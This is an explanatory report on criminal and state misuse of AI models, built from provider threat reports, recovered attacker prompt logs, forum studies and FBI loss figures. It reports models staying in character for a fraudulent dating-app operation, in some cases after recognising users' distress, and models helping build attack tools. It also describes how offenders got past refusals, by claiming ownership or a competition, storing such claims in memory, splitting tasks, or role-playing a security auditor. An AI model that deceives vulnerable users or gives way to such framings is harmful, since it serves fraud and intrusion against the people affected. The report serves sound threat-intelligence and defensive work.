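# How criminals and states use AI models, and whether coordinated attacks on AI systems exist

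## What is being claimed, and where do the findings come from?

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Since 2024 the companies that build them have published reports on customers who use them for fraud, hacking, espionage and propaganda, and security firms, journalists and academics have added other findings. A threat actor is any person or group that carries out or attempts malicious activity, whether for money, for politics or on a government's orders. Threat intelligence means published or shared findings about who attacks whom, how, and with what tools. Most of what the public knows about the misuse of AI is threat intelligence, and much of it comes from the companies whose products the offenders used.

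Regular reporting began on 14 February 2024, when OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) and Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) described the same five state-linked hacking groups: two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia. OpenAI had closed the groups' accounts. It has published reports regularly since, and Microsoft published new research on the subject in March 2026. Google (2025), published in January, covers how government-backed groups used Gemini in 2024. TechTarget reported that Google had found such groups from more than 20 countries. Google updated the study in November 2025 and by February 2026 described its report as quarterly. The newest edition, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), came out on 16 November. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, began its series on 23 April 2025 with *Detecting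 and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) and added reports in August and November 2025 and in September 2026.

### Three questions

"Coordinated AI attacks" can mean that people use AI to do harm, that they do so in organised campaigns, or that people coordinate attacks on AI systems themselves. Showing that one of these happens doesn't settle whether the others do. For example, a fraudster who uses a chatbot to polish an email is misusing AI, but may be working alone and isn't attacking the chatbot.

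People are clearly misusing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the company had by October 2025 disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules. Some ran scams, some hacked, and some ran covert influence operations, which are attempts to sway public opinion by people who hide who they are. The disagreement is about how much the models matter. This is called uplift, meaning how much more a person achieves with AI than they would have without it. For example, Anthropic (2025) banned a seller of malware (malicious software) who, in its judgement, could not write or repair the malware's core parts, such as the encryption, without Claude's help.

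Companies measure uplift against different baselines, which makes their statements hard to compare. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines it as the extra harm an actor causes with AI, and assesses speed, scale and depth. OpenAI judged in February 2024 that GPT-4 gave hackers only "limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what free, non-AI tools already offered. The malware seller might show large uplift by Anthropic's measure but little by OpenAI's if a ready-made kit would have done the same job. Any figure for uplift in a real case is partly a guess, because nobody can observe how the same crime would have gone without the model.

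An organised campaign is sustained activity towards one goal by several people, or by one person acting for an organisation, with shared tools or tasking. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) described one that the company nicknamed Dark Clark. Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America and recruited local people. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that these recruits apparently had no idea whom they worked for. The best sign of organisation was that the operators used the chatbot to update their bosses, as Huo (2026) notes in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*.

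An attack's skill and size used to be a fair sign of organisation, but they are much weaker evidence now. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a hacktivist (a hacker with a political cause), several profit-seeking individuals and a state espionage operator who each kept up attacks on many victims. Anthropic says any of these efforts would have needed a team of specialists a year earlier. The change is partly due to agents, models that plan and carry out a series of actions with software tools.

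Coordination is narrower than organisation because it requires separate actors to knowingly act together. The May 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes a clear case, in which prominent criminal actors partnered to plan a mass break-in through a flaw in a popular administration tool. An intelligence agency that runs a campaign with its own staff is organised, but it is not coordinating with another actor. Similar methods are even weaker evidence of coordination. The five groups in the February 2024 reports all asked for help with basic code, and most also used the models to research targets or technologies. Microsoft's explanation is that attackers have common tasks to perform whatever their motives.

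Google divides its May report into "AI as a Tool", for attacks that people carry out with AI, and "AI as a Target", for attacks on AI systems. It puts jailbreaks, meaning wording that gets a model to give help its makers trained it to refuse, under "AI as a Tool". In these cases the user fools the model in order to use it against someone else. For instance, one group told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor so that it would help them find flaws in routers.

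Attacks on AI systems take several forms. Attackers can target the AI supply chain, which is the software libraries, resellers, evaluators and connectors through which companies build and use models. They can also use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or document so that an AI system that reads it will act for them. Distillation means training one model on another model's answers, and owners call it an attack when someone does it at scale against their terms. In February 2026, Google said it had seen private companies and researchers make frequent attempts to copy models this way. It said it had seen no direct attacks on the most capable models by advanced persistent threats (APTs), which are skilled, usually state-backed hacking groups that security firms track over years.

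One incident can fall into both of Google's categories. In a case from Anthropic's September report, criminals stole victims' API keys, the secret codes that let software use a paid model at the key owner's expense. They then used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

### Five kinds of evidence

Providers have the closest view, because everything a customer types into a hosted model passes through the provider's computers. Anthropic's first report describes its method. Programs called classifiers check requests and answers for signs of harm, and other tools summarise large volumes of conversations to reveal patterns of misuse. Investigators then look into the suspicious accounts and ban them. Google also combines review by analysts with analysis by language models.

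People who ask a model to translate a paragraph or tidy a script usually have innocent reasons, so OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) stresses patterns of behaviour over isolated exchanges. Leads sometimes come from outside the AI company. In early 2024 Microsoft was tracking more than 300 threat actors, 160 of them working for states. It detected AI use from servers and other infrastructure it already knew were theirs, and passed the findings to OpenAI so that OpenAI could look for misuse on its own platform.

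This gives providers unusually candid evidence. Operators explain what they want, complain when it fails, and paste in internal paperwork. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that had ChatGPT polish work reports in which the operators discussed how to avoid exposure. But providers can't directly see what users do with the answers outside the chat. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) acknowledges that the company does not always know how material from its products spreads. In three of the four cases in its first report, Anthropic could not confirm that the scheme had worked in the real world. Offenders also move between suppliers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) mentions a Chinese influence operator who used more than one company's model. Nor can providers see models that run on offenders' own computers,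 which is why Schneier (2025), in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, expected these reports to offer only a "brief window".

Security firms investigate break-ins at the victim's request, examining the logs, the stolen passwords and any software the intruder left behind. They can establish how the intruder got in and what was taken, which an AI provider often cannot, but they learn about any use of AI only if the intruder left signs of it. One intruder did so in the second quarter of 2026, according to CyberInsider's account of Google's September report. The attacker was inside an organisation's cloud systems and had combined a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of ready-made instructions for agents. Google owns Mandiant, a firm that investigates break-ins, and also runs Gemini, so its reports draw on evidence from both victims and its own AI service. This work also informs practical advice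 such as Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), a guide to limiting the damage from agent-driven intrusions.

Other findings come from attackers' own machines. Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor keep a log of the user's prompts on the user's computer. In *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, Biasini (2026) and five colleagues at the security research group Cisco Talos analyse a large collection of these logs from threat actors' machines. Such logs can show how one person uses models from different suppliers. In one instance, an actor gave up on a model with safeguards and switched to an uncensored version, which did the task without question. The original model's provider would have seen only that the actor's requests stopped.

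Biasini credits the finds to attackers' mistakes, so the logs probably include few careful attackers. One of the three kinds of activity the group found was research into software flaws, including for bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay to people who report such flaws. Much of this research is legal, and it isn't always clear from a prompt log whether its author meant to report a flaw or exploit it.

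Code can also contain signs that an AI model helped write it. The criminals in Google's coordination case had a script that exploited a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, to get around two-factor authentication, the second check that many services make after a password. Google's analysts found long, tutorial-style comments, a made-up severity score and textbook-neat formatting. They concluded with high confidence that an AI model had helped, and they did not think it was Gemini. Such stylistic evidence reveals little about who wrote the prompts or how far they would have got without the model, and an attacker could delete the comments. Malware that queries a model while it runs gives firmer evidence. PROMPTSPY, a program that spies on Android phones, has a prompt written into its code and sends descriptions of the victim's screen to a named version of Gemini.

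Finally, academics collect posts from criminal forums, where offenders advertise, trade and ask each other for help, and sort them by topic and date. These posts can reveal details that company case reports leave out, such as prices, boasts, complaints about sellers, and accounts from offenders who tried a model and found it useless. They are poor evidence of actual crimes, because people choose what to post and sellers exaggerate. Companies also watch these markets. Google has reported underground shops that offer AI tools for writing malware, finding software flaws and phishing (tricking people with false messages into handing over passwords or opening harmful files).

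### How to read a provider's report

Provider reports now follow a common format. Each case describes the actor, then what the actor did with the model, then the impact and the company's response. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) also covers what the operators did without AI, which is useful because that is most of the work in many campaigns. Impact is the least standardized part. For influence operations, OpenAI has used the Brookings Institution's Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. None of the five operations in its May 2024 report scored above 2, the level for activity on several platforms that never reaches genuine communities. Hacking cases have no such common scale. Companies nearly always respond with a ban, often along with new detection measures and a warning to other companies or the authorities. Companies choose which cases to publish,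 and Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found.

Attribution is the judgement of who was behind an operation. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) shows how companies support an attribution. The accounts' activity overlapped with groups that two security firms, Proofpoint and Volexity, already tracked, and it fitted the interests of Chinese intelligence. The email address behind at least one ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. The shared address is stronger evidence than the fit with a government's interests, because other people can share those interests. Anthropic described a commercial service that ran over a hundred fake social media accounts. It said only that the service's messages were consistent with state-affiliated campaigns, and that it had not confirmed the connection. In these reports, "consistent with" means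 that the evidence does not rule out a connection, though readers often read it as a stronger claim.

Companies label the actors they track in different ways. Anthropic numbers the actors it catches as Generative Threat Groups, or GTGs. GTG-20006 is a Russian espionage actor, while GTG-50014 covers several sets of suspected affiliates of a criminal collective called ShinyHunters, so one number can cover more than one person or team. Google uses UNC, for "uncategorised", when its analysts have grouped activity together but not yet settled who is responsible. The label is used for both criminals and spies; UNC6780 is a criminal group that calls itself TeamPCP, while UNC5673 has links to China. An APT number, as in APT27, marks a group that analysts think they know well enough to name as a lasting, usually state-backed, actor. Microsoft names groups after weather, with Blizzard for Russia, Typhoon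 for China, Sandstorm for Iran and Sleet for North Korea. OpenAI tends to nickname the operation rather than the people, and called the work of an Israeli company named STOIC "Zero Zeno", after the founder of Stoic philosophy.

These naming systems do not match exactly. Microsoft calls a group of Russian military hackers Forest Blizzard, while other researchers use the names APT28 or Fancy Bear. Microsoft says only that its group "overlaps with" theirs, because each firm defines a group by the evidence it has. Anyone who adds up the groups in several companies' reports will therefore count some of them twice.

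## What do offenders ask language models to do?

Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds of the accounts used Claude to develop malware. Far fewer used it to steer an attack from inside a victim's network, though some uses of that kind grew over the year.

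### What 832 banned accounts wanted

Anthropic banned more accounts than this during the year. Guru and colleagues kept the ones with enough detail to classify, so the sample probably leaves out many people who asked a question or two and gave up. The company wrote a summary of what each account had done, and the researchers matched the summaries to MITRE ATT&CK, a long-standing database of attackers' methods. ATT&CK sorts techniques under 14 tactics, which are an attacker's aims at each stage, such as getting in, avoiding detection and stealing data. The accounts used Claude for all 14 tactics and for 482 different techniques. An account that used it for several things counts in several rows here:

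| What the account used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Developing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Disabling or weakening security tools | 54.9% |
| Moving between computers inside a network | 6.5% |

People also built tools other than viruses and ransomware. Guru and colleagues' examples include custom scripts, programs that manage many online accounts automatically, and ways to stop websites from recognising a browser. Fraudsters may want these as much as hackers do.

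The users of most accounts asked for help preparing an attack. Few requests were for help attacking cloud services or the software that controls who can log in to a company's computers, although both are common targets in real break-ins. Attackers may use older tools or another company's model for these steps.

The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts: how threatening the actor is, how much the model contributed to the harm the actor asked for, and the actual or potential impact. Security teams traditionally multiply such factors, so a zero in one makes the whole risk zero. Guru and colleagues add them so that someone who has built working malware gets a meaningful score even if nobody has found a victim. The score therefore measures how worrying a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

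By this measure, the share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also say that the number of actors using AI for hacking is growing, but a selected set of banned accounts can't show that.

The requests changed less than the risk figure did. Use of Claude to list the user accounts inside a victim's system rose by 8.9%, and use for automated data theft rose by 6.2%. Use for building attack tools fell by 12%, and use for phishing fell by 8.6%. The most common techniques stayed much the same, and the median account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year. Movement between computers on a network made up only 0.7% of the activity the researchers recorded. The risk figure rose more because the growth was concentrated in the activities that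 carry the most weight in the score.

An actor's skill was a poor guide to how many techniques they used. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports an average of about 16 for the least skilled and 20 for the most skilled. The number of techniques was only weakly correlated with the risk score, at 0.27 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The riskiest accounts stood out because they used Claude for hands-on work inside networks. The 54 accounts that used it to move between computers had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. This finding is partly circular, since the score gives extra weight to such work.

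A list of techniques can also fail to show what makes an operation dangerous. One spying campaign from 2025 received the maximum risk score of 100, yet it used 30 techniques, about as many as each of dozens of medium-risk accounts. Its operators had built software around Claude Code that let it chain the stages of an attack and carry them out with little human input. ATT&CK has no entry for this. Using an agent did not by itself set the campaign apart, since 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code.

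### What happens after the request

Anthropic's counts don't measure how well the answers worked. The prompt logs that Cisco Talos recovered from attackers' machines provide some evidence of this, because many contain errors, complaints and results. Talos calls the collection significant but doesn't say how many logs or people it covers, so readers can't calculate percentages from it.

Talos found offenders using models to write malicious software, run criminal operations on a larger scale, and look for software flaws. In all three, some handed over whole jobs instead of asking for snippets of code. The operator of a bulk email system often typed only "u do it" or "figure out what is exactly wrong", and left the model to inspect the server, choose a fix and apply it. A Chinese-speaking operator gave a coding assistant goals and occasional hints while trying to get free access to AI services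 and surveillance camera feeds. The assistant carried out more than 4,200 actions in two sessions, most of them commands to the computer.

Much of the work was routine upkeep. A Turkish-speaking operator had hijacked other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, with as many as 582 connected at once, and asked a model to log in to servers, repair faults and test changes. Talos found nothing in the conversations that directly tied the model to the mining tools, so even a criminal who uses AI every day may have committed the main crime without it.

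Models sometimes refused requests or asked for proof of permission. One declined to attack a live website without written authorisation, and in other sessions models asked apparent novices to prove that they had permission. Most actors got past such objections by claiming to own the target or to be taking part in a hacking competition. Some saved the claim in the assistant's memory to avoid repeating it, and others split the work into pieces that looked harmless on their own. One model built the basic version of a tool for knocking websites offline before objecting strongly to it. Biasini acknowledges in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) that the models are "in a tough spot", because professional security testers make similar requests.

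Many of the projects worked badly. The bulk email operator's messages failed a basic authenticity check throughout the period the logs cover, and Gmail began to limit them. A substantial share of the sessions were spent on faults that the model's earlier changes had caused. A Brazilian operator had a model try about 1.9 million passwords without a successful login. The Chinese-speaking operator's attempt to take over a server also failed.

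Others did real damage. A French-speaking operator, whom Talos rates as a novice-to-intermediate programmer, built a system to steal passwords and other secrets through a publicly known flaw in web software. Its target list held 9,180 hosts, and the stolen files appear to come from 54 of them. A Spanish-speaking operator set up an agent to look for weaknesses in small apps that run inside Telegram, and in at least one case the agent copied a database with more than 1,300 users. The operators of the Hephaestus toolkit divided intrusions among more than a dozen specialised agents and broke into a series of targets, mostly in Southeast Asia. Talos concludes that a user's existing skill largely determines how much they can achieve with a model.

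### What offenders tell each other

Banned accounts and prompt logs come from people who were already using models. Criminal forums give a view of a wider population.

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts for words connected with AI. Their main sample has 97,895 discussion threads that began between November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. Some of the search words, such as "model" and "prompt", have everyday meanings, so the total is a poor measure of how much offenders discuss AI. The researchers analysed 3,203 of the threads by hand, choosing some at random, some by topic, and some by using a language model to find discussion of AI-assisted programming. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

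The researchers describe their findings as "prosaic". Forum members were very interested in AI, and some found it a real time-saver for programming, but mostly in their day jobs and hobby projects. Those who used it for crime mainly used it in place of web searches and cheat sheets. For the technical parts of crime, members still relied on ready-made scripts that other people sold or gave away. The main criminal uses of AI were in money-making schemes that had depended on automation long before ChatGPT, such as spam websites, fake social media accounts and romance scams. Even these schemes needed a lot of manual editing and supervision.

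Hughes and colleagues later extended the search to July 2026 and found one large change. From January, many forum members began using Claude for programming, much as software companies did. They mostly used it for the ordinary code that an illegal business needs. Newcomers complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it, and other members announced projects they had finished with AI, then complained that they couldn't make money from them.

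A second study found that fraud communities rarely mention AI. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, counted AI terms in nine communities on Dread, a large forum on the anonymity network Tor. Of about 373,000 posts and comments between February 2018 and January 2026, 1,102 (0.30%) contained such a term. Mentions rose from an average of 1.4 per month before ChatGPT's release to 29.1 per month afterwards. The hacking community produced 62% of them, while the communities for discussing banks and money laundering produced only eight mentions in total.

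Sundriyal and colleagues found AI terms in about 1% of the hacking community's content and in less than 0.2% of the content at any other stage of fraud. These figures are hard to reconcile with their claim that AI "saturates" the communities where offenders share knowledge. However, the percentages understate recent interest because they include almost five years of posts from before ChatGPT, and a word count misses anyone who uses a model without naming it.

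Offenders who discuss AI mostly talk about mainstream products. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, studied 163 conversations on 21 forums between January and July 2025. Of the 61 that mentioned legal products, 32 mentioned ChatGPT, 17 DeepSeek and 12 Claude. Forum members also discussed 27 products made for crime, but only six of these came up more than twice. WormGPT had the most mentions, at 13. Experienced members often suspected that such tools were scams or just jailbroken ChatGPT. Hughes and colleagues report that the developers of one such tool told a forum much the same. They also found that interest in these products had fallen since early 2024.

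Forum listings also rarely involve models without safeguards. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 32 that did among 16,106 listings collected from three forums. Most of the 32 advertised an application built on an uncensored model, and most of the rest gave instructions for setting one up.

### Malware that calls a model

In most of these cases, a person asks a model for help and then uses the answer. Some malware sends its own requests to a model while it runs on the victim's device.

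HONESTCUE, which Google described in February 2026, is a program that downloads and starts other malware. It requests some of the code it needs from Gemini and turns the reply into a working program in the computer's memory, without saving it as a file. This makes detection harder, because security software often looks for known pieces of code in files. The request can also look harmless to the AI provider, since many ordinary programs download and start other software.

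PROMPTSPY, an Android program, uses Gemini to make choices rather than to write code. It sends Gemini descriptions of the victim's screen, and Gemini replies with where to tap or swipe. Screens differ between phones, so an author using fixed instructions would have to account for many layouts.

Both programs do things that malware could already do. Their reliance on a hosted model, though a strength, is also a weakness because they need an internet connection and an API key that the provider can cancel. Such malware also seems to be rare on the open market. Hughes and colleagues found no serious malware with a built-in language model for sale on the forums.

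Google's overall judgement has changed considerably since its first study. In January 2025 it reported that government-backed groups were getting productivity gains from Gemini but had not developed new capabilities. In November 2025 it highlighted malware that calls a model while running, and in its September and November 2026 reports it emphasized attackers' shift to agents. The change is partly due to Google's sources. The first study covered how people used Gemini, while the later reports also draw on malware samples and break-ins, where Google can find other companies' models in use.

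The evidence from Anthropic and Talos fits the shift to agents, since most of Anthropic's banned accounts used an agentic coding tool and many people in the logs delegated whole tasks. The change came later and was smaller on the forums. Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion before 2026 of using agents to run the logistics of cybercrime, and what they found after that was mostly about dull administrative work and running fake accounts.

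### Where the findings conflict

Hughes and colleagues agree with Talos that skilled people get more out of AI than beginners do, but both differ from Anthropic on how much beginners get. Anthropic concludes that AI can now carry out advanced steps inside a network for less sophisticated attackers. Hughes and colleagues found that beginners got little from AI and that ready-made scripts served them better.

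Part of the difference comes from what each group measured. Anthropic classified what people used Claude for, and a beginner can ask for many advanced things without getting them to work in a real attack. For example, the person who wanted to knock websites offline understood little about programming, but got a basic tool out of the model and seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs. This person then struggled to fix and extend the tool, because they had to argue with the model again for every repair. Someone counting techniques would consider this person a capable attacker, despite the frustration evident in their complaints.

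The researchers also disagree about how well safeguards work. Talos found that they gave little protection, but Hughes and colleagues found "compelling evidence" that they hold beginners back. After late 2024, forum members complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually stopped working within days. The two groups of users probably wanted different things. Forum members were often looking for wording that would unlock a model in general, whereas many people in the logs asked for help with specific tasks that a security tester might also request.

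Hughes and colleagues also claim that a safeguard that a determined person can get round may still add enough trouble and cost to keep others from using a model at scale. The prompt logs are a poor test of this, because people who gave up early would have left few prompts in them.

The sources conflict more sharply over whether people use language models to find new software flaws. Hughes and colleagues saw no credible accounts of anyone doing so. Yet Talos describes skilled users who assembled "pipelines of zero-days" to report or sell, and the criminals Google described with the two-factor exploit almost certainly had a model's help with at least the code. Timing may explain some of the difference, since most of the forum evidence is from before 2026. The forums in the Cambridge archive are also open to anyone, and the researchers acknowledge that this evidence shows little about closed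 groups or larger actors.

Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI had brought large gains, AI-based tools and guides would have turned up for sale. That is a reasonable test for mass-market crime but a weak one for skilled groups. Dupont and colleagues point out that people on these forums have good reasons to keep their most valuable knowledge to themselves. Some posters may also be undercover security analysts.

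None of these datasets measures what share of all criminal AI use is hacking. Anthropic's 67.3% is a share of selected accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity, so it doesn't measure how many of the criminals who use AI write malware. If the forums are representative, criminals use AI more for fraud and other money-making schemes than for hacking, and in those schemes they need persuasive text and images more than code.

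## How do criminals make money with AI?

Criminals who use AI still make money in old ways, by persuading people to hand it over or by stealing data that the owner will pay to keep private. In the scams that AI companies have documented, language models write many of the messages, and in some recent data thefts AI agents did nearly all the technical work. It is hard to tell whether AI has made crime much more profitable, because few figures on criminal income separate the crimes that involved AI from the rest.

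### A romance scam from advertisement to payment

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) breaks scams into the "ping" (first contact), the "zing" (stirring up emotion) and the "sting" (extracting money). In one example, which OpenAI named Date Bait, scammers very likely based in Cambodia used a fake dating agency to target young men in Indonesia.

The scammers found their targets through paid advertisements on social media. They used ChatGPT to write promotional texts for a high-end dating and escort service called Klub Romantis, and one of them also used it to make a logo. They chose keywords such as "golf", "yachts" and "fine dining" to target men with expensive tastes. Anyone who followed the link reached a chatbot instructed to pose as a flirtatious receptionist. It offered a menu of types of women and relationships, then sent the man to the messaging app Telegram with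 a promotional code. This meant workers only spent time on men who had shown some interest.

The long conversation on Telegram combined automated replies with messages from workers using ChatGPT. The receptionist sent increasingly romantic and sexual messages and led the target to a fake dating platform, where a feed showed AI-generated announcements congratulating fictitious clients on their prizes. Once the target trusted the receptionist, a "mentor" took over and used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing him to complete "tasks". Each task, such as buying a VIP card, supporting a woman in a competition or paying a hotel deposit, cost more than the last.

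The scammers called the final payment the "kill". They invented a fee or settlement to justify it. One letter demanded 20.5 million rupiah to correct a fictitious data error. That is about $1,200, although OpenAI's caption gives $12,000. When a victim had paid as much as he could, they blocked him and marked the case as closed. The money moved by ordinary bank transfer or digital wallet.

The gang also used ChatGPT for office work. It translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, analysed the accounts, and produced daily reports that listed each victim, the staff assigned to him and the amount the scammers hoped to eventually take. At least one user, who gave "scammer" as an occupation, asked for tax advice.

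These records suggest that the gang dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify either figure, and workers may have exaggerated their results to please their supervisors. The company also doubts that AI-written text determined whether the schemes in its cases succeeded or failed. It attributes much of Date Bait's reach to the targeted advertisements, which scammers could buy before ChatGPT existed.

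A second Cambodian operation, which OpenAI named False Witness, targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. The scammers posed as lawyers from at least six fake firms and offered to recover the losses. They also ran a website that imitated the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, where Americans report online fraud. They mostly used ChatGPT to translate messages, sometimes asking for "American English" or a lawyer's style. They also used it to produce a fake bar association card and confidentiality agreements meant to stop victims from seeking help elsewhere. The scammers promised to charge nothing until the victim had the money back, then asked for deposits, consultation fees and a 15% "service fee".

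According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), investment scammers often make contact through a text message, social media, an advertisement or a dating app, and then introduce the target to a group of supposed experts. The target sends cryptocurrency to a fake trading platform, which shows invented profits to encourage larger deposits. If the target tries to withdraw the money, the scammers demand taxes and fees. Chat models let scammers quickly generate thousands of conversations that differ from target to target. Scammers use other AI tools to produce fake videos and voices of celebrities or executives endorsing the investment.

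People still do much of the work, and many of them have no choice. The FBI says that the groups behind these scams, mostly in Southeast Asia, use trafficking victims as forced labour. *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (Burns Koven, 2026), given to a US Senate committee, reports that payments to one kind of long-running investment scam drop during the week of Chinese New Year. Burns Koven, who heads cyber threat intelligence at the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis, takes the drop as a sign of where the scammers are. It also suggests that the scams depend on staff, since software could keep running through the holiday. But the pattern began around 2022, before scammers could have automated many of their conversations.

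### Dating apps that charge by the message

An app studio in China ran the largest automated fraud in Anthropic's September 2026 report. It used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps for American users and to pose as most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Users had a limited allowance for matches and messages, and bought coins to refill it. The studio therefore earned money throughout each conversation, rather than from one large theft at the end, and had a reason to keep users talking as long as possible.

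Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people. Claude produced about 2.36 million messages in that time, or roughly 90 per person. The studio's instructions told the personas never to admit being automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to move the user through a fixed series of stages. Other parts of the software invented likes and visitors, and tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

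About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid for each message, video call and social media follow. Their main job was to do what Claude could not, such as appearing live on camera, so that users would believe the other profiles were real too. For their messages, a smaller AI model from another company suggested three replies, and they tapped one.

Claude rarely refused to take part. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and nothing in any single chat showed that the user was paying under false pretences. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, including some in which users mentioned serious illness or acute distress, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, but Claude still stayed in character.

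Anthropic gives no figure for the studio's income, but the case shows that one operator can keep tens of thousands of romantic conversations going at once. Date Bait never approached that scale, even with its receptionists, mentors and supervisors.

### Data theft and extortion

ShinyHunters is a collective known for stealing data on a large scale and threatening to leak it unless the victims pay. Anthropic tracks its suspected affiliates as GTG-50014. These affiliates had their own tools and ways of working, so the figures in this case come from several operations.

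A French-speaking affiliate who used the name frkoo searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and access keys that developers had left in the code by mistake. The search system used ten rented cloud computers to download the apps and take them apart. It then checked what it found and sent working keys to a Telegram group. A second system collected stolen access tokens for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The two systems provided the initial access for most of the confirmed break-ins that Anthropic links to frkoo.

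Another affiliate specialised in companies that hold other companies' data. It broke into one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of the provider's customers. It also copied more than 2,100 sets of tokens for Microsoft's corporate login system, covering more than 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. These tokens show that a user has already logged in, so a thief may be able to use them without a password. AI agents did nearly all of this work.

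Other break-ins were even faster. At one business software company, the attackers went from first access to bulk theft within hours. In another case, the attackers started with one stolen developer token and fully controlled the victim's cloud systems about three hours later. Speed matters because a victim who notices the intrusion can cancel the stolen keys.

Anthropic says people in most of its hacking cases still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. The ShinyHunters affiliates typically gave an agent a general goal, such as finding out what a stolen key gave access to, and let it study the system, write scripts and keep trying. Often the operator may not have understood the victim's network. The agents thus replaced a good deal of technical knowledge, but somebody still had to decide what to do with the data.

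The affiliates tried to make money in several ways. The operators took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to press the company to pay. One attacker claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted. Frkoo ran an online shop for stolen card details, with a map of the cardholders' addresses, under a web address that imitated the French national police. Some affiliates also stole AI access keys, which have their own resale market.

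Frkoo's agents could break into a company in an afternoon, but Frkoo was also careless and exposed one of the operation's servers and several of its passwords.

Anthropic doesn't say whether any of the victims paid. The closest it comes to giving a price is in a separate case, where a Russian-speaking criminal stole about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it, either as a ransom or from other buyers. The asking price is weak evidence of what the criminal earned, especially since the victim was the only obvious buyer.

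### What is known about the proceeds

The FBI's annual report has the clearest official figures. In 2025, the bureau received 22,364 complaints with AI-related information, with reported losses of $893 million. This was 4.3% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses from all online crime. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) notes that the FBI had not published such a figure before, so there is no earlier year to compare it with.

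The share varies a good deal between crimes. In business email compromise, the fraudster poses as a manager or supplier to redirect a company's payments.

| Type of crime | All reported losses, 2025 | Losses in AI-related complaints | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.65 billion | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Employment fraud | $362.9 million | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $929.3 million | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
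| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2.13 billion | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Ransomware | $32.3 million | $0 | 0% |

These figures depend on what victims noticed and chose to mention. Someone who spent three months chatting with a model may still believe they were talking to a person. The FBI argues that the gap between AI-related and total investment losses shows how many victims don't realise AI was involved, but the gap could also exist because most investment scams used no AI. The figures may also include scams that didn't use AI, since a complaint might mention AI only because the scammer was selling shares in a fake AI company.

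The figures are even less informative about data theft. Only 16 ransomware complaints mentioned AI, and none reported a loss. The FBI warns that its ransomware totals are artificially low because they usually exclude lost business and repairs, and some organisations don't report an amount. A company is also unlikely to know whether the intruder typed the commands or an AI agent did.

Chainalysis approached the question from the criminals' side. Some scammers buy face-swapping software, deepfake tools or language models from Chinese-language sellers and pay in cryptocurrency, which leaves a public record. Burns Koven compared scams that had made such payments with scams that had not:

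| Average or median per scam | With visible payments to AI sellers | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average total takings | $3.2 million | $719,000 |
| Median takings per day | $4,838 | $518 |
| Average transfers received per day | 35.1 | 3.89 |

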